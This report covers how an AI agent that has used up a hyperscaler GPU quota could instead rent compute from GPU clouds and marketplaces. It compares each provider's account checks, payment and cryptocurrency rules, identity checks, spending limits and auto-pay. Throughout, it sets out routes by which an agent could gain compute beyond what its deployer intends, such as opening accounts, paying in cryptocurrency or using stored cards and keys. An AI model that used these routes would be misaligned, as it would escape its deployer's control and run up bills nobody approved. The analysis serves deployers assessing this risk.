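# Specialized GPU clouds and compute marketplaces as routes around hyperscaler quotas for AI agents

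## What does a cloud quota limit, and why does it stop at one provider?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once, and companies train and run most large AI models on GPUs. Few users own enough GPUs, so most rent them from a cloud company, which keeps the machines in its data centers and charges by the hour or the second. The largest general cloud companies are called hyperscalers, and the three relevant here are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft, whose cloud is Azure. Each sets a quota, which is a cap on how much GPU hardware one customer may run at once.

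AI agents are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or calling a cloud provider's interface. An agent with access to a cloud account can start machines there, and its deployer (the person or organization that runs the agent and answers for its accounts and bills) may rely on the quota to limit how many. But an agent that runs into a quota at a hyperscaler such as AWS might try a GPU cloud or a compute marketplace instead. GPU clouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs that they own or operate, and compute marketplaces are platforms on which independent owners offer GPU machines for rent. How far the agent would get depends on what a quota is and on what these other sellers require of a new customer.

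### What a quota counts

Google Cloud defines its quotas as the maximum number of resources of a given type that a customer can create, if those resources are available. Among the three hyperscalers, AWS applies this limit to an account within one Region (a geographical group of data centers), Google to a project (a container for a customer's machines and settings), and Microsoft to a subscription. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a request to start a machine fails if it would take the account over its quota in that Region.

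Providers also count quotas in different units. Google counts GPUs by model, so a project has one quota for H100s in a region and another for L4s. AWS counts virtual processors (vCPUs), the ordinary computing cores that come with each machine, not GPUs. In an AWS example, a customer replaces two 96-vCPU machines with one newer machine that uses all 192. The quota stays the same even though the GPUs are of different generations and very different power, so an AWS quota is a rather loose measure of how much AI work an account can do. Azure also counts vCPUs, and according to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, a new machine must fit within both the quota for its machine family and a total for the region.

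Most of these caps are regional, so a customer with quota in both Frankfurt and Ireland can use both, although an increase in one does not raise the limit in the other. Google limits this total for new accounts and projects with a second, global cap on GPUs of all types in all regions. In Google's example, which uses CPUs rather than GPUs, a project with room for 48 more in one region but only 32 more under the global cap can start 32.

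None of these caps limits how long the machines run. A project with a quota of eight GPUs can keep all eight busy for a year, about 70,000 GPU-hours, without exceeding the quota. Preventing this requires a spend limit, which caps how much an account can spend in a given period.

New accounts often start with a GPU quota of zero, and their owners must request more. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default of 0 vCPUs for the machine families with Nvidia GPUs and 5 for standard machines.

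The outcome of a quota request varies. TU Delft ICT Innovation, which advises researchers at the Dutch university, tells them that AWS usually handles a quota change in less than one working day. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes asking for a single GPU to adapt a Korean text-to-speech model, at an estimated cost of $35 to $140 a month. Google's console offered a new value "between 0 and 0", and Google rejected the request. Two anecdotes can't establish how often either outcome occurs, but they show that a zero quota is a real obstacle for some honest customers and a formality for others.

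### What quotas are for

Google says that quotas protect other users from unforeseen spikes in usage. Microsoft says they guard against customers' mistakes, such as deployments of the wrong size, as well as "deceptive or inappropriate consumption" and unexpected demand. The Delft guide emphasizes cost, saying that low starting quotas keep customers from unknowingly spending more than they intend. Quotas therefore share out scarce hardware and limit the damage from fraud and surprise bills.

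A quota works well against an agent that starts a hundred machines because of a bug, which is close to the case Microsoft describes. The providers' stated purposes don't cover an agent that seeks more compute than its deployer wants it to have. This gap shows in how easily quotas can rise. AWS raises them automatically as an account's usage grows, and Google's may rise with use over time. Microsoft offers an interface that lets software request increases, and describes it as a tool for "end to end automation" of such requests. An agent with permission to use that interface could file the request itself.

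An agent that requests a higher quota won't necessarily get it. According to *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, another thread on Google's forum, automated systems evaluate most requests, using criteria that include the availability of resources and how long the customer has used Google Cloud. These are sensible ways to judge whether Google can serve a customer and expect payment, but they don't show whether the deployer knows about its agent's request. A deployer that wants the quota to limit its own agent has to deny the agent permission to change it.

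### Quota and capacity

Microsoft defines quota as a subscription's permission to deploy a certain number of machines, and capacity as the computing resources available in the chosen location. Azure checks the two separately, so a customer with plenty of quota can still fail to get a machine. Google warns that this can happen on its cloud too.

Shortages and quotas stop an agent in different ways. A quota at AWS has no effect on what Google will rent out, whereas a shortage of a popular chip can affect every seller at once. In August 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive of CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, was citing sold-out capacity. But a shortage isn't a deliberate safeguard, and it can ease overnight. Older chips, which are enough for many jobs, may also be available when the newest are sold out.

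### The other suppliers

CoreWeave is the GPU cloud closest to a hyperscaler in scale. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a competitor to AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud, with 1.5 gigawatts of active power across its data centers in mid-2026. It also sells its services as a complement to theirs. The products it announced with its second-quarter results include a private fiber link to other large clouds, beginning with Google Cloud, so that customers can run AI work across several providers. Using two suppliers is normal commercial practice, so a deployer's second account need not look odd.

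Lambda is a GPU cloud unrelated to the AWS product of the same name. Lambda says it offers anything from a single on-demand machine to dedicated clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs. Customers can start and stop the single machines through a web console or software.

Runpod sits between a GPU cloud and a marketplace, selling Secure Cloud, which runs in professional data centers, and Community Cloud, which runs on machines provided by individual owners. According to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, the company accepts no new hosts, though existing ones continue to rent out their hardware. Other companies also supply machines for Secure Cloud, and Runpod examines the business health and past performance of new partners before selecting them. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by a semiconductor research firm, notes that Runpod does not explicitly state which provider's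 hardware a customer will use.

Vast.ai is a true compute marketplace, where hosts range from individuals with one gaming PC to high-grade data centers and set their own prices. In the same rating, Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain that Vast.ai generally gives only the location of the underlying provider. This makes it harder to trace where an agent's work is running, because the marketplace holds the customer's account but a separate host runs the machine.

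### Four gates between a customer and a GPU

Any customer, human or software, has to get through four gates before a rented GPU starts work:

1. **An account.** The provider must have the customer on its books, after whatever identity or company checks it makes.
2. **A payment.** The customer must have a card, prepaid credit or another means of payment that the provider accepts.
3. **The provider's limit.** The request must fit within the quota, spend limit or other cap on that account.
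4. **Free capacity.** A suitable machine must be available.

A hyperscaler's quota is the third gate, and it applies only at that company. Before starting a machine, AWS adds up what the account is already running in that Region. It does not count machines that the customer rents from Lambda or Google, or runs in their own office. A quota of zero at AWS therefore leaves the account open and the card valid, and it does not affect any of the four gates at Vast.ai.

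A customer who leaves a hyperscaler still faces limits. CoreWeave sets its own quotas for each customer organization and also checks them separately from capacity. A second provider has its own four gates, some less strict than the hyperscaler's and some perhaps stricter. The fourth, GPU availability, can stop even a paying customer who is under every cap. That is why Runpod introduced a feature in June 2026 that saves a customer's order for an out-of-stock GPU and sends an email when one becomes available.

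### Three situations for an agent

The number of those gates an agent has to get through by itself depends on what someone has already given it. In each situation below, the account is the one at the second provider, where the agent would go after reaching its hyperscaler quota.

| What the agent has | Account | Payment | Provider's limit | Free capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An API key to an account that a person opened | A person has dealt with it | Usually a person has dealt with it | Still applies | Still applies |
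| A payment method but no account | The agent must open one | The provider must accept the method | Applies as for a new customer | Still applies |
| Neither | The agent must open one | The agent must first find money or a payer | Applies as for a new customer | Still applies |

An API key is a secret string that lets software act on an account without a person logging in. The first situation is now an ordinary product. Runpod (2026) runs a server that connects AI coding agents to its platform, and since June 2026 users have been able to sign an agent in to it without storing a key on disk. The agent can then find GPU types and manage running workloads from plain-language instructions. In November 2026, Runpod began letting customers choose which of its services each new key can reach, with no default to full access. Older keys kept working as before. This gives a deployer some control over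 what the agent can do at Runpod, but it doesn't restrict a key to another company's account.

In the second situation, which payment systems for software buyers have recently made practical, the agent can pay, but the provider may want a name, a document or a card in a person's name before it opens an account. In the third, the agent starts with nothing and needs both money and an account. A deployer can also move an agent from one situation to another without meaning to. Leaving a company card number where the agent can read it moves the agent from the third situation to the second, and storing a Runpod key in the same place moves it to the first.

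### A strong question and a weak one

People who ask whether agents can get around hyperscaler quotas may be asking a weak question or a strong one. The weak question is whether an agent that has used up its quota can get some GPUs elsewhere. The strong question is whether it can end up with as much compute as it would have had if the hyperscaler had set no quota.

A single successful rental is enough to settle the weak question. For an agent with a working API key to a funded account, the answer is close to yes, because the provider built the key for that purpose and the only remaining constraints are the account's limit and the available stock. The agent may need only a few GPUs, since one is enough to run or adapt a small AI model, as the customer with the Korean speech project hoped to do.

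The strong question sets a much higher bar. The agent would have to find large amounts of available capacity and get past each new provider's own limit, or else spread the work over many accounts and go through the first two gates again for each one. The process also changes with the size of the order. Lambda says a customer can launch a single machine within minutes of deciding to, but it sends anyone who wants a dedicated cluster to its sales team, where a person will ask who the customer is.

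## What must a customer show and pay with to open an account?

An agent that has used up its hyperscaler quota and has no account elsewhere must sign up with another provider. GPU providers differ widely in what they require to open an account and pay. CoreWeave staff must approve an organization before anyone in it can sign in. Vast.ai asks for a working email address and a deposit of at least $5. Lambda and Runpod fall between these two and rely mostly on the customer's payment card.

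### CoreWeave: approval by a sales team

CoreWeave's sales team must approve an organization before it can open an account, according to the company's sign-in documentation as of November 2026. The team then emails an invitation to the person who created the organization, who activates the account and becomes its administrator. The documentation doesn't list the approval criteria, so the check could be a short call or a close look at the customer's finances.

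CoreWeave's current instructions mention no card before activation, but the 2024 version of its *Quickstart Guide* describes a sign-up form followed by a page for card details. The form already contained the user's name and email address, apparently from an earlier application. Some customers then reached a screen headed "Account Pending Review" and had to contact support.

In 2026 CoreWeave announced SUNK Self-Service. SUNK is CoreWeave's software for running large training jobs across many GPUs, and the announcement is about how research teams set up their clusters. Despite its name, SUNK Self-Service doesn't offer new customers a way to open an account.

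CoreWeave approves the whole organization and doesn't examine each person or program that later uses the account. An administrator can invite colleagues without going back to the sales team, or have CoreWeave copy users automatically from the company's staff directory. Software can also create and delete clusters through CoreWeave's APIs once someone in the organization has created an access token. The sales check is therefore a serious obstacle for an agent whose deployer has never dealt with CoreWeave, but it hardly affects one whose deployer is already a customer and has given it a token.

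CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, last modified in June 2022, set its default payment rules. CoreWeave bills for most services monthly, after the customer has used them. It automatically charges invoices under $20,000 to the customer's card, and customers must pay larger ones by bank transfer within 15 days. Customers who reserve capacity in advance sign an order form that sets its own payment dates. By billing after use, CoreWeave in effect lends customers up to a month of GPU time, so it has a good commercial reason, unrelated to AI agents, to find out who they are.

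### Lambda: a major credit card

A Lambda customer who wants a single machine doesn't have to talk to the sales team, but does need an acceptable credit card. Lambda's undated *Managing billing* tells customers to add the card before they launch anything. Lambda then makes a $10 pre-authorization charge, which it refunds within a few days. To do this, it asks the bank that issued the card to set the money aside without completing a sale. If the bank agrees, Lambda knows that the card is active and that the bank will pay at least $10. If the bank refuses, Lambda rejects the card.

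Lambda accepts only major credit cards, not debit or prepaid cards, probably because it invoices weekly for machines the customer has already used. By then, a prepaid card or the bank account behind a debit card may be empty. With a credit card, the bank pays Lambda and collects from the holder later. Identity checks alone can't explain the rule, because banks check debit card holders much as they check credit card holders.

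Lambda also restricts where customers can buy from. It flags purchases over a VPN (a service that hides where a user is connecting from) as suspicious, though many companies routinely route their staff through one. It supports purchases from only 44 countries and territories, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union except Lithuania. India, Brazil and China are not on the list, so even honest customers with good cards can't buy from there. Through these rules, Lambda learns roughly where a purchase comes from, which probably helps against fraud, but little about who is buying.

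Lambda's billing rules don't require a passport or company registration. An agent that has its deployer's US credit card number might therefore have everything the payment form requires, unless the issuing bank asks the cardholder to approve the charge.

### Runpod: money in advance

Runpod requires customers to pay before they use any compute. Its *Billing overview*, also undated, describes a balance of prepaid credit that customers draw down as their machines run. A new customer can deposit as little as $10, but must hold at least an hour's worth of credit to start a machine. Runpod stops the customer's machines when the balance reaches zero, so a customer who disappears owes little. This may be why Runpod accepts more kinds of payment than Lambda does.

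Runpod takes Visa, Mastercard, American Express and the other cards that its payment processor, Stripe, supports. It accepts prepaid cards, but says that customers who use them should deposit at least $100 at a time, ten times the usual starting amount. It also accepts cryptocurrency through outside payment processors, once the customer has completed any required know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who the customer is, usually from identity or company documents. A business can contact Runpod's sales team to request invoicing for transactions over $5,000. At Lambda, too, customers who want to buy in bulk on business terms end up talking to a person.

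The customer's bank can also block a payment that Runpod would have accepted. Banks watch for unusual payments, and a first charge of several thousand dollars from a GPU company could well prompt a call to the cardholder. In its advice on declined cards, Runpod suggests contacting the bank before a large deposit. Runpod doesn't control the bank's check, and a deployer shouldn't count on it.

Runpod doesn't refund credit or let customers withdraw it, so someone who paid with a stolen card could spend the credit on computing but couldn't get it back as cash. This limits one kind of fraud but doesn't stop an agent that wants the computing.

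### Vast.ai: an email address and a deposit

Before renting a machine on Vast.ai, a customer must create an account, click a link in a verification email and add at least $5 in credit. According to Vast.ai's *Billing*, the marketplace accepts major credit cards through Stripe and cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com. The page is undated but must be fairly recent, because Vast.ai's help pages still listed Coinbase instead of BitPay in February 2025, and the current page describes Coinbase as a former payment option.

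An email check shows that whoever opened the account can read mail at that address, which software can do as easily as a person. Vast.ai seems to need little other information about its customers. They can add personal or company details to their invoices, but if they leave those fields blank, Vast.ai addresses the invoice to the account's email address.

Vast.ai lets customers transfer credit to other users, so the cardholder's name may not identify the person who uses the machines. Companies have ordinary uses for this, such as funding a colleague's work. But a deployer who gives an agent full access to a funded account also lets it send the credit to other users, and Vast.ai warns that such transfers are irreversible.

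Vast.ai customers' card numbers go directly to Stripe, so Vast.ai never sees or stores them. Stripe also handles cards for Runpod, so it could notice the same card at both companies, which neither company could do alone.

### Why a card doubles as an identity check

Some cloud companies openly treat payment details as proof of identity. Akamai, which runs a general-purpose cloud, tells trial customers that it needs a valid payment method "to confirm your identity", even though it won't charge them during the trial. DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* explains that the small prepayment the company takes from PayPal customers "verifies your account".

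A card payment can serve as an identity check because a bank has usually done one already. Before issuing a credit card, the bank establishes the applicant's name and address and judges whether that person will repay. The GPU seller doesn't see the bank's file. It sees a card number, a billing address and an approval, and relies on them to lead back to a traceable person. If the customer turns out to be mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account, for example, investigators can ask the bank about the cardholder.

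GPU clouds also have a financial reason to refuse cards that look stolen. A cardholder who doesn't recognize a charge can dispute it, and the bank may then take the payment back from the seller, which can't recover the computing time it supplied. A deployer might also try to dispute charges that its agent ran up, although the bank may be reluctant to refund a customer who gave the agent the card.

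Neither of these features requires the cardholder to be present. A protocol called 3D Secure comes closer to requiring this. When a customer enters a card number, the seller's checkout sends details of the purchase to the bank that issued the card. The bank can then ask the cardholder to approve the payment, for example in a banking app or with a code sent to a phone, and the checkout receives the result. OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?* tells customers to complete any such prompts and adds that some banks block certain online or international payments by default.

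Genesis Cloud, a GPU cloud, accepts only credit cards that support 3D Secure, "to prevent fraud", according to Panchal's *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services* (April 2025). The company also places a $1 hold on the card for seven days. Customers with a good reason to use another kind of card can write to the support team, which may approve it case by case.

For an agent, 3D Secure is harder to get through than a pre-authorization. Anyone with the right card details can pass a pre-authorization, but a 3D Secure prompt goes to the cardholder's phone or banking app, so an agent that has the card number but can't reach the phone has to wait for a person. However, banks can approve purchases that look low-risk without a prompt, and the cardholder often has to approve a card only once, when adding it to an account. A manager who approves a $10 test charge also hasn't necessarily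 agreed to let an agent rent GPUs for the rest of the year.

Some providers also limit how many accounts one card can support. According to Panchal, Genesis Cloud doesn't by default accept a card that already belongs to another of its accounts. Alibaba Cloud's *Payment FAQ*, updated in January 2026, allows each bank card on only one account at a time and rules out prepaid, virtual and gift cards. Such rules matter most for an agent that wants a lot of compute, since spreading work over many Genesis Cloud accounts would take many bank-issued cards. The same card could still open one account at Genesis Cloud and another at Lambda, because neither company's rule covers accounts with other providers.

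### What a cryptocurrency payment shows

A cryptocurrency payment shows that someone who controls a digital wallet authorized a transfer. On most networks, anyone can see the wallet's address and trace where its money came from, but the record contains no name. No issuing bank has assessed the payer's credit, and nobody is asked to approve the purchase unless the wallet's owner has set this up. Software that holds the wallet's secret key can make the payment without a person's involvement.

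Cryptocurrency appeals to sellers mainly because payments are final. The payer can't ask a bank to reverse them, so a GPU cloud that accepts cryptocurrency avoids the risk of disputed charges, but it loses much of the customer information that a card reveals. Vast.ai can usually refund unspent credit bought by card, but it doesn't refund credit bought with cryptocurrency.

Paying in cryptocurrency isn't always anonymous. Runpod and Vast.ai both receive cryptocurrency through payment companies, which may run their own identity checks on payers. Runpod tells customers to complete "any required KYC verification" before their first cryptocurrency payment. This wording suggests that only some payers are checked, but Runpod doesn't say what triggers a check. In general, payment companies may ask for more information when the payment is larger or when the payer's location or wallet looks risky.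 A payer who uses an account at a large cryptocurrency exchange has typically already shown that exchange an identity document.

Having a wallet therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can open an account. If the payment processor requires a passport, an agent without a person behind it has no genuine one to present. If the processor requires no identification, the agent only has to meet the seller's own account rules. Vast.ai and Runpod still require customers to sign up, while a few newer services accept payment from software without an account.

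### An identity document or a deposit

Latitude.sh, a cloud company that rents out whole servers, limits what an account can do until its owner has verified it, which the company says keeps the platform secure and prevents abuse. To unlock the whole platform, the customer first adds a credit card, on which Latitude.sh places a temporary $5 hold. The customer then either uploads a government-issued identity document through a Stripe service or buys $100 of credit by card or with cryptocurrency.

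Latitude.sh therefore accepts $100 in advance in place of a passport. The deposit helps with unpaid bills because it covers the first losses, and with spam because a spammer who needs 50 accounts would have to tie up $5,000. It is much less useful against an agent that wants GPUs. The $100 is credit for servers, so a customer who was going to spend at least that much loses nothing by paying early. Runpod's higher minimum for prepaid cards seems to be a similar trade, with a larger deposit making up for a card that provides less information about its holder.

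Akamai gives new customers instant access and $100 in trial credit if they provide a valid payment method, but this offer excludes GPUs. A business can instead apply for up to $5,000 in credit without a credit card, and can later pay by bank transfer or purchase order. A GPU cloud that wanted to slow down agents with payment details and little else would achieve more by excluding GPUs from instant accounts than by requiring a $100 deposit.

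The table brings together the rules for a new customer at the four main providers, with Latitude.sh and Genesis Cloud for comparison.

| Provider | Check on a new customer | Payment methods | Date of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Sales team approves the organization and sends an invitation | Card for invoices under $20,000, bank transfer for larger ones | Approval: November 2026. Payment: June 2022 |
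| Lambda | $10 pre-authorization, purchase from a supported country | Major credit cards only | Undated |
| Runpod | KYC where required for cryptocurrency | Cards through Stripe, cryptocurrency, invoices above $5,000 | Undated |
| Vast.ai | Verified email address | Cards through Stripe, cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com | Undated, later than February 2025 |
| Latitude.sh | $5 card hold, then an identity document or $100 in credit | Credit card, with cryptocurrency as an option for the $100 | Undated |
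| Genesis Cloud | $1 card hold and 3D Secure | Major credit cards, no prepaid cards by default | April 2025 |

Companies can change these rules quickly, and may ask for more than their public pages mention, even from a customer who meets every requirement in the table. In its terms for British public-sector buyers, the French cloud company OVHcloud (2024) reserves the right to request supporting documents. It may also refuse to activate an account if the client's information is incomplete, inaccurate or fraudulent.

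### Who may hold an account

The terms of service assume that the customer is a person or an organization. CoreWeave's terms require an individual customer to be at least 18 and legally able to agree to them, and anyone who opens an account for a company to have the authority to bind it. The *Self-Service Terms* (2026) of VESSL, a smaller GPU cloud, apply to "each individual or organization" that registers and also set a minimum age of 18. VESSL can demand proof of age and suspend the account if it isn't satisfied. The *Terms of Service* of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, require the account holder to be a person of at least 16 who supplies valid information at sign-up.

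An AI agent isn't a person or an organization, so it can't truthfully make these statements for itself. It could perhaps fill in the form for a deployer who has agreed to the terms. CoreWeave's terms don't cover that case, because they describe a natural person creating the account. A court might have to decide whether a deployer is bound by terms that its agent accepted without permission.

Software can tick a checkbox, so terms of this kind don't stop it from opening an account. They give the provider grounds to close the account later and establish who owes the money. Runpod's terms also forbid customers whose accounts it has terminated from registering again, according to ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' legal terms. ConductAtlas finds similar clauses at 270 of the 343 platforms it follows. To enforce such a ban, a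 provider must recognize a returning customer, which is harder when its main records are an email address and a cryptocurrency payment. A ban at Runpod also doesn't prevent the customer from opening an account at Vast.ai.

The terms also exclude some customers by location or legal status, separately from any legal duty to verify identity. CoreWeave's customers must declare that they aren't in a country under comprehensive American sanctions or on a list of prohibited parties. Runpod's terms, dated March 2026, contain a similar prohibition, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas. Both providers rely on the customer's word unless they check further.

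Once a person or company holds a Vast.ai account, software may act on it, as at Runpod. The *Vast.ai Documentation* lists commands that let software search for, rent and shut down machines. Customers can also create API keys with specified permissions.

Vercel has added a term for this arrangement to its contract. According to a Vercel notice reposted on the website Host Hunters, "Third-Party Tools" means any outside script, service or automation that a customer allows into an account, whether or not it uses AI. The definition includes agents from other companies, and Vercel says it added the term to make responsibilities explicit.

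Older contracts hold the account holder responsible without mentioning AI. OVHcloud's terms treat any order sent from a client's account as the client's own, expressly including orders sent through a software interface. CoreWeave's 2022 contract makes the customer responsible for everything that happens on the account, including the actions of contractors and "agents", which presumably meant human representatives. For trial access, CoreWeave applies the same rule to activity "whether authorized or unauthorized". A company whose AI agent rents GPUs through its account will therefore probably owe the bill, even if nobody there approved the rental.

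## How much can a new account rent?

A company will probably owe whatever its agent runs up, so it has good reason to ask how large the bill could get. GPU clouds and marketplaces set their own limits, but they don't all limit the same thing. CoreWeave and DigitalOcean limit the number of machines, much as the hyperscalers do. Runpod caps how much an account can spend in an hour, and Vast.ai stops a customer's machines when the money in the account runs out.

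Like a quota, a cap on dollars per hour doesn't limit how long an agent can keep renting. A prepaid balance limits total spending, but not how quickly the agent spends it.

| Provider | Limit on a new account | How the limit rises |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | A number of machines that depends on the customer's plan, with no default published | Support ticket |
| DigitalOcean | No GPU machines | Prepayment, payment history or a request |
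| Runpod | $80 an hour, and the prepaid balance | Account history or a request to support for the hourly limit, deposits for the balance |
| Vast.ai | The prepaid balance, with no maximum number of machines stated | Deposits |
| Lambda | None stated in its guides | Not stated |
| Latitude.sh | $100 on hourly plans | Consistent payments up to $500, then the sales team |

### CoreWeave: a quota for each type of machine

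CoreWeave keeps a separate quota for each combination of organization, machine type, zone and compute class. A zone is one of its data-center locations, and the compute class is either default or spot. CoreWeave can take back spot machines while the customer is still using them. An organization that rents machines with eight H100s therefore has two quotas in each zone that offers them, one for default machines and one for spot. An agent that fills one quota may still have room under another.

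AWS rejects a request that would take an account over its quota. CoreWeave accepts as much of the request as fits in the organization's headroom, which is its quota minus the machines it already has or is waiting for. For example, if an organization with a quota of ten machines is using seven and an agent asks for six more, CoreWeave queues three and discards the rest of the request. The agent can therefore use the whole quota without knowing its size, though it may have to wait for free machines.

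The rule is stricter for CoreWeave's largest systems. GB200 and GB300 machines come in groups of 18, joined by Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. CoreWeave rounds an oversized request down to whole groups, so an organization with room for 17 machines gets none, and one with room for 40 gets 36.

An agent can't exceed its quota by dividing its machines into groups within a zone. CoreWeave customers group their machines into node pools, and an autoscaler (software that adds machines as the work increases) can expand each pool up to a maximum the customer sets. If an organization's quota is ten machines, two pools of the same type with a maximum of ten each have to share those ten, even though their maximums add up to 20.

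CoreWeave sets these quotas according to the customer's subscription plan and says they are meant to ensure fair use and prevent abuse. It publishes no default number, so an outsider can't tell how many machines a new customer typically gets. Customers can see their own quotas in CoreWeave's web console, but to raise one they must submit a support ticket, which a CoreWeave employee presumably reviews. An agent could write the ticket, but it would have to give that employee a reason for the increase.

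### DigitalOcean: a higher limit for a prepayment

DigitalOcean publishes its default limits in *Resource Limits for Teams and Products*, which it last verified in November 2026. The company sorts customers into five tiers, which determine how many virtual machines of each kind a team can run. DigitalOcean calls these machines Droplets, and a GPU Droplet may contain more than one GPU.

| Tier | Prepayment to reach it | Machines of all kinds | GPU machines |
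|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | $50 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | $250 | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | $1,000 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | $4,000 | 100 | 16 |

Customers in the lowest tier can't rent any GPUs, as on many new hyperscaler accounts. But a one-time prepayment can raise their tier immediately, according to DigitalOcean's *How to View Resource Limits for Teams*. The customer with the Korean speech project, whom Google refused even one GPU, could have rented one from DigitalOcean by prepaying $50. In the highest tier, renting 16 machines requires a prepayment of $4,000, or $250 per machine.

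The prepayment goes toward the customer's later bills, like Latitude.sh's $100 deposit. DigitalOcean's limit for an agent with funds therefore depends mostly on how much the agent can pay up front.

Customers can also get higher limits without prepaying. DigitalOcean may raise a team's limits automatically as the team builds a record of paid invoices, and a customer can request an increase through a form that asks for a reason. But if an administrator of the customer's organization has adjusted the team's limits, DigitalOcean disables both prepayment and the request form for that team. A deployer can use this setting to stop an agent from prepaying to move up a tier, provided the agent doesn't have the administrator's access.

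As of September 2025, Vultr, another general-purpose cloud company, capped both the number of machines an account could hold and what they could cost. Customers who wanted more had to give the size of their organization, describe what they would use the machines for, and type their name to confirm that the information was accurate.

### Runpod: $80 an hour

By default, Runpod limits each account to $80 an hour of spending across everything it uses, including storage. The company says the limit protects customers from unexpected charges caused by misconfigured work or runaway processes. Microsoft gives a similar reason for its quotas.

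The number of GPUs this limit allows depends on the GPU model. At a round price of $3 an hour each, $80 pays for 26 GPUs. The table uses the prices on Runpod's *Rent a cloud GPU. Any model. Under 30 seconds* in late November 2026 and excludes storage, which would use a little of the limit.

| GPU | Price per hour | GPUs within $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | $0.89 | 89 |
| H100 PCIe | $2.89 | 27 |
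| H100 SXM | $4.39 | 18 |
| H200 | $5.29 | 15 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 10 |

A new Runpod account can therefore rent a few servers' worth of fairly recent GPUs, which is plenty for a small AI model but far less than one of Lambda's dedicated clusters.

A dollar limit roughly tracks how much AI work an account can do, and does so better than AWS's count of ordinary processors, because more powerful GPUs usually cost more. But the limit loosens when prices fall. If the price of an H100 halved, the same $80 would rent twice as many, even though nobody at Runpod or the deployer had decided to allow that.

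The limit also does little to restrict slow, steady spending. An account that spends $80 an hour spends $1,920 in a day and $57,600 in 30 days. Runpod raises the limit automatically as an account builds up history, but it doesn't publish how quickly or by how much. An agent that rents GPUs and pays on time presumably builds up the same history as a person would. Instead of waiting, a customer can ask support for a higher limit and describe the intended use.

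Runpod has a separate limit for Serverless, a service that starts and stops copies of a customer's program, called workers, as requests arrive. According to Runpod's support site, the limit depends on the account's balance, and a customer needs at least $100 for up to ten workers and about $300 for 30. Customers with a high enough balance can raise the limit to 60 themselves, but must contact support to go further. DigitalOcean also gives higher limits to customers who pay in advance, but Runpod customers only have to hold the money in their account and can spend it on workers afterwards.

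Latitude.sh starts new accounts much lower, with a $100 spending limit on its hourly plans. The limit rises to $500 after consistent payments, and customers who want more must contact the sales team. Latitude.sh doesn't say whether the limit covers a day, a month or the customer's total unpaid balance. At $3 per GPU-hour, $100 would pay for eight GPUs for about four hours, so an agent with a larger job would soon have to wait or persuade the sales team to raise its limit.

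### Vast.ai: machines stop at zero

Vast.ai sells only prepaid credit. According to its *Billing* page, it updates each customer's balance every few seconds and automatically stops the customer's machines when the balance reaches zero. A stopped machine loses its GPUs but keeps its data, and Vast.ai keeps charging for storage, so the balance can become negative. If the customer has no card on file, Vast.ai eventually destroys the machines and the data.

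Customers with an established record get a grace period before this happens. Vast.ai bases its length on the account's average daily spending, so heavier users can go further into debt. The extra time seems to let them save their data but not use GPUs for free, because the machines have already stopped. A new account has little or no spending history, so its grace period is probably short.

Vast.ai's billing page lists no hourly spending limit and no maximum number of machines. With $100 in its account, an agent could rent one GPU at $3 per hour for 33 hours, or 33 GPUs at that price for one hour if enough owners were offering them. Each offer has an end date, after which the machine stops, but the customer can then rent another.

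In addition to its hourly limit, Runpod stops machines when an account's credit reaches zero. It also requires an hour's credit before a machine can start, so a customer with the minimum deposit of $10 can start one with three H100 PCIe cards, which together cost $8.67 an hour, but not one with four.

Prepayment limits spending only if the provider stops the machines when the money runs out, and DigitalOcean doesn't stop most of them. *How to Manage Serverless Inference Prepayment* explains that an empty balance halts a few DigitalOcean products, such as access to hosted AI models, while others keep running and add to the bill. In its example, a customer prepays $500, then spends $100 on hosted models and $250 on Droplets, which leaves $150 for the products that require prepayment. If the Droplets used up that $150 too, they would keep running. A deployer who moves an agent from Runpod to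 DigitalOcean therefore can't rely on a $500 prepayment to cap its spending.

### Lambda: no published default

Lambda is the hardest of the four main providers to assess. As of December 2025, Lambda's *Overview* of its on-demand service lists machines with one to eight GPUs but gives no per-account maximum. Lambda's billing guide directs customers to a page where they can monitor their costs, but mentions no spending cap. Lambda may well have unpublished limits, since a company that lets strangers use GPUs before paying has good reason to watch new accounts closely.

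In early 2025, Lambda's *Cloud API* limited software to one launch request every ten seconds. Even if each request started only one eight-GPU machine, an agent could in principle add 48 GPUs a minute until Lambda ran out. The rule protects Lambda's systems from too many requests but barely restricts spending.

Lambda bills after use, so its customers have no prepaid balance that could run out. According to its *Billing* page, it charges for a machine until the customer terminates it, even if the machine is idle. An eight-GPU machine running for a week uses 1,344 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4,000 at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, compared with the $10 test charge on the customer's card.

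Lambda is more careful with its 1-Click Clusters. A customer reserves one in advance and, once Lambda approves the reservation, receives an invoice due within ten days.

### How auto-pay refills a balance

A prepaid balance looks like a firm ceiling, but most customers don't want their work to stop because they forgot to add $50. Runpod and Vast.ai therefore offer auto-pay, which charges a saved card whenever the balance gets low. At Runpod it works as follows:

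1. The customer saves a credit card, turns on auto-pay, and chooses a threshold and an amount.
2. The customer's machines run, and Runpod deducts their cost from the balance.
3. When the balance falls close to the threshold, Runpod charges the card for the chosen amount.
4. If the bank approves the charge, Runpod adds the money to the balance and the machines keep running.
5. When the balance gets low again, Runpod repeats the charge, but it tries the card at most once an hour.

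With auto-pay, a person may need to be involved only in the first step. Without it, an account with $100 can spend $100, and then someone has to decide whether to add more. Auto-pay adds money without another decision, and the amount the customer chose determines how much can be added each hour. Total spending then depends on how long the agent keeps running and how long the card keeps working.

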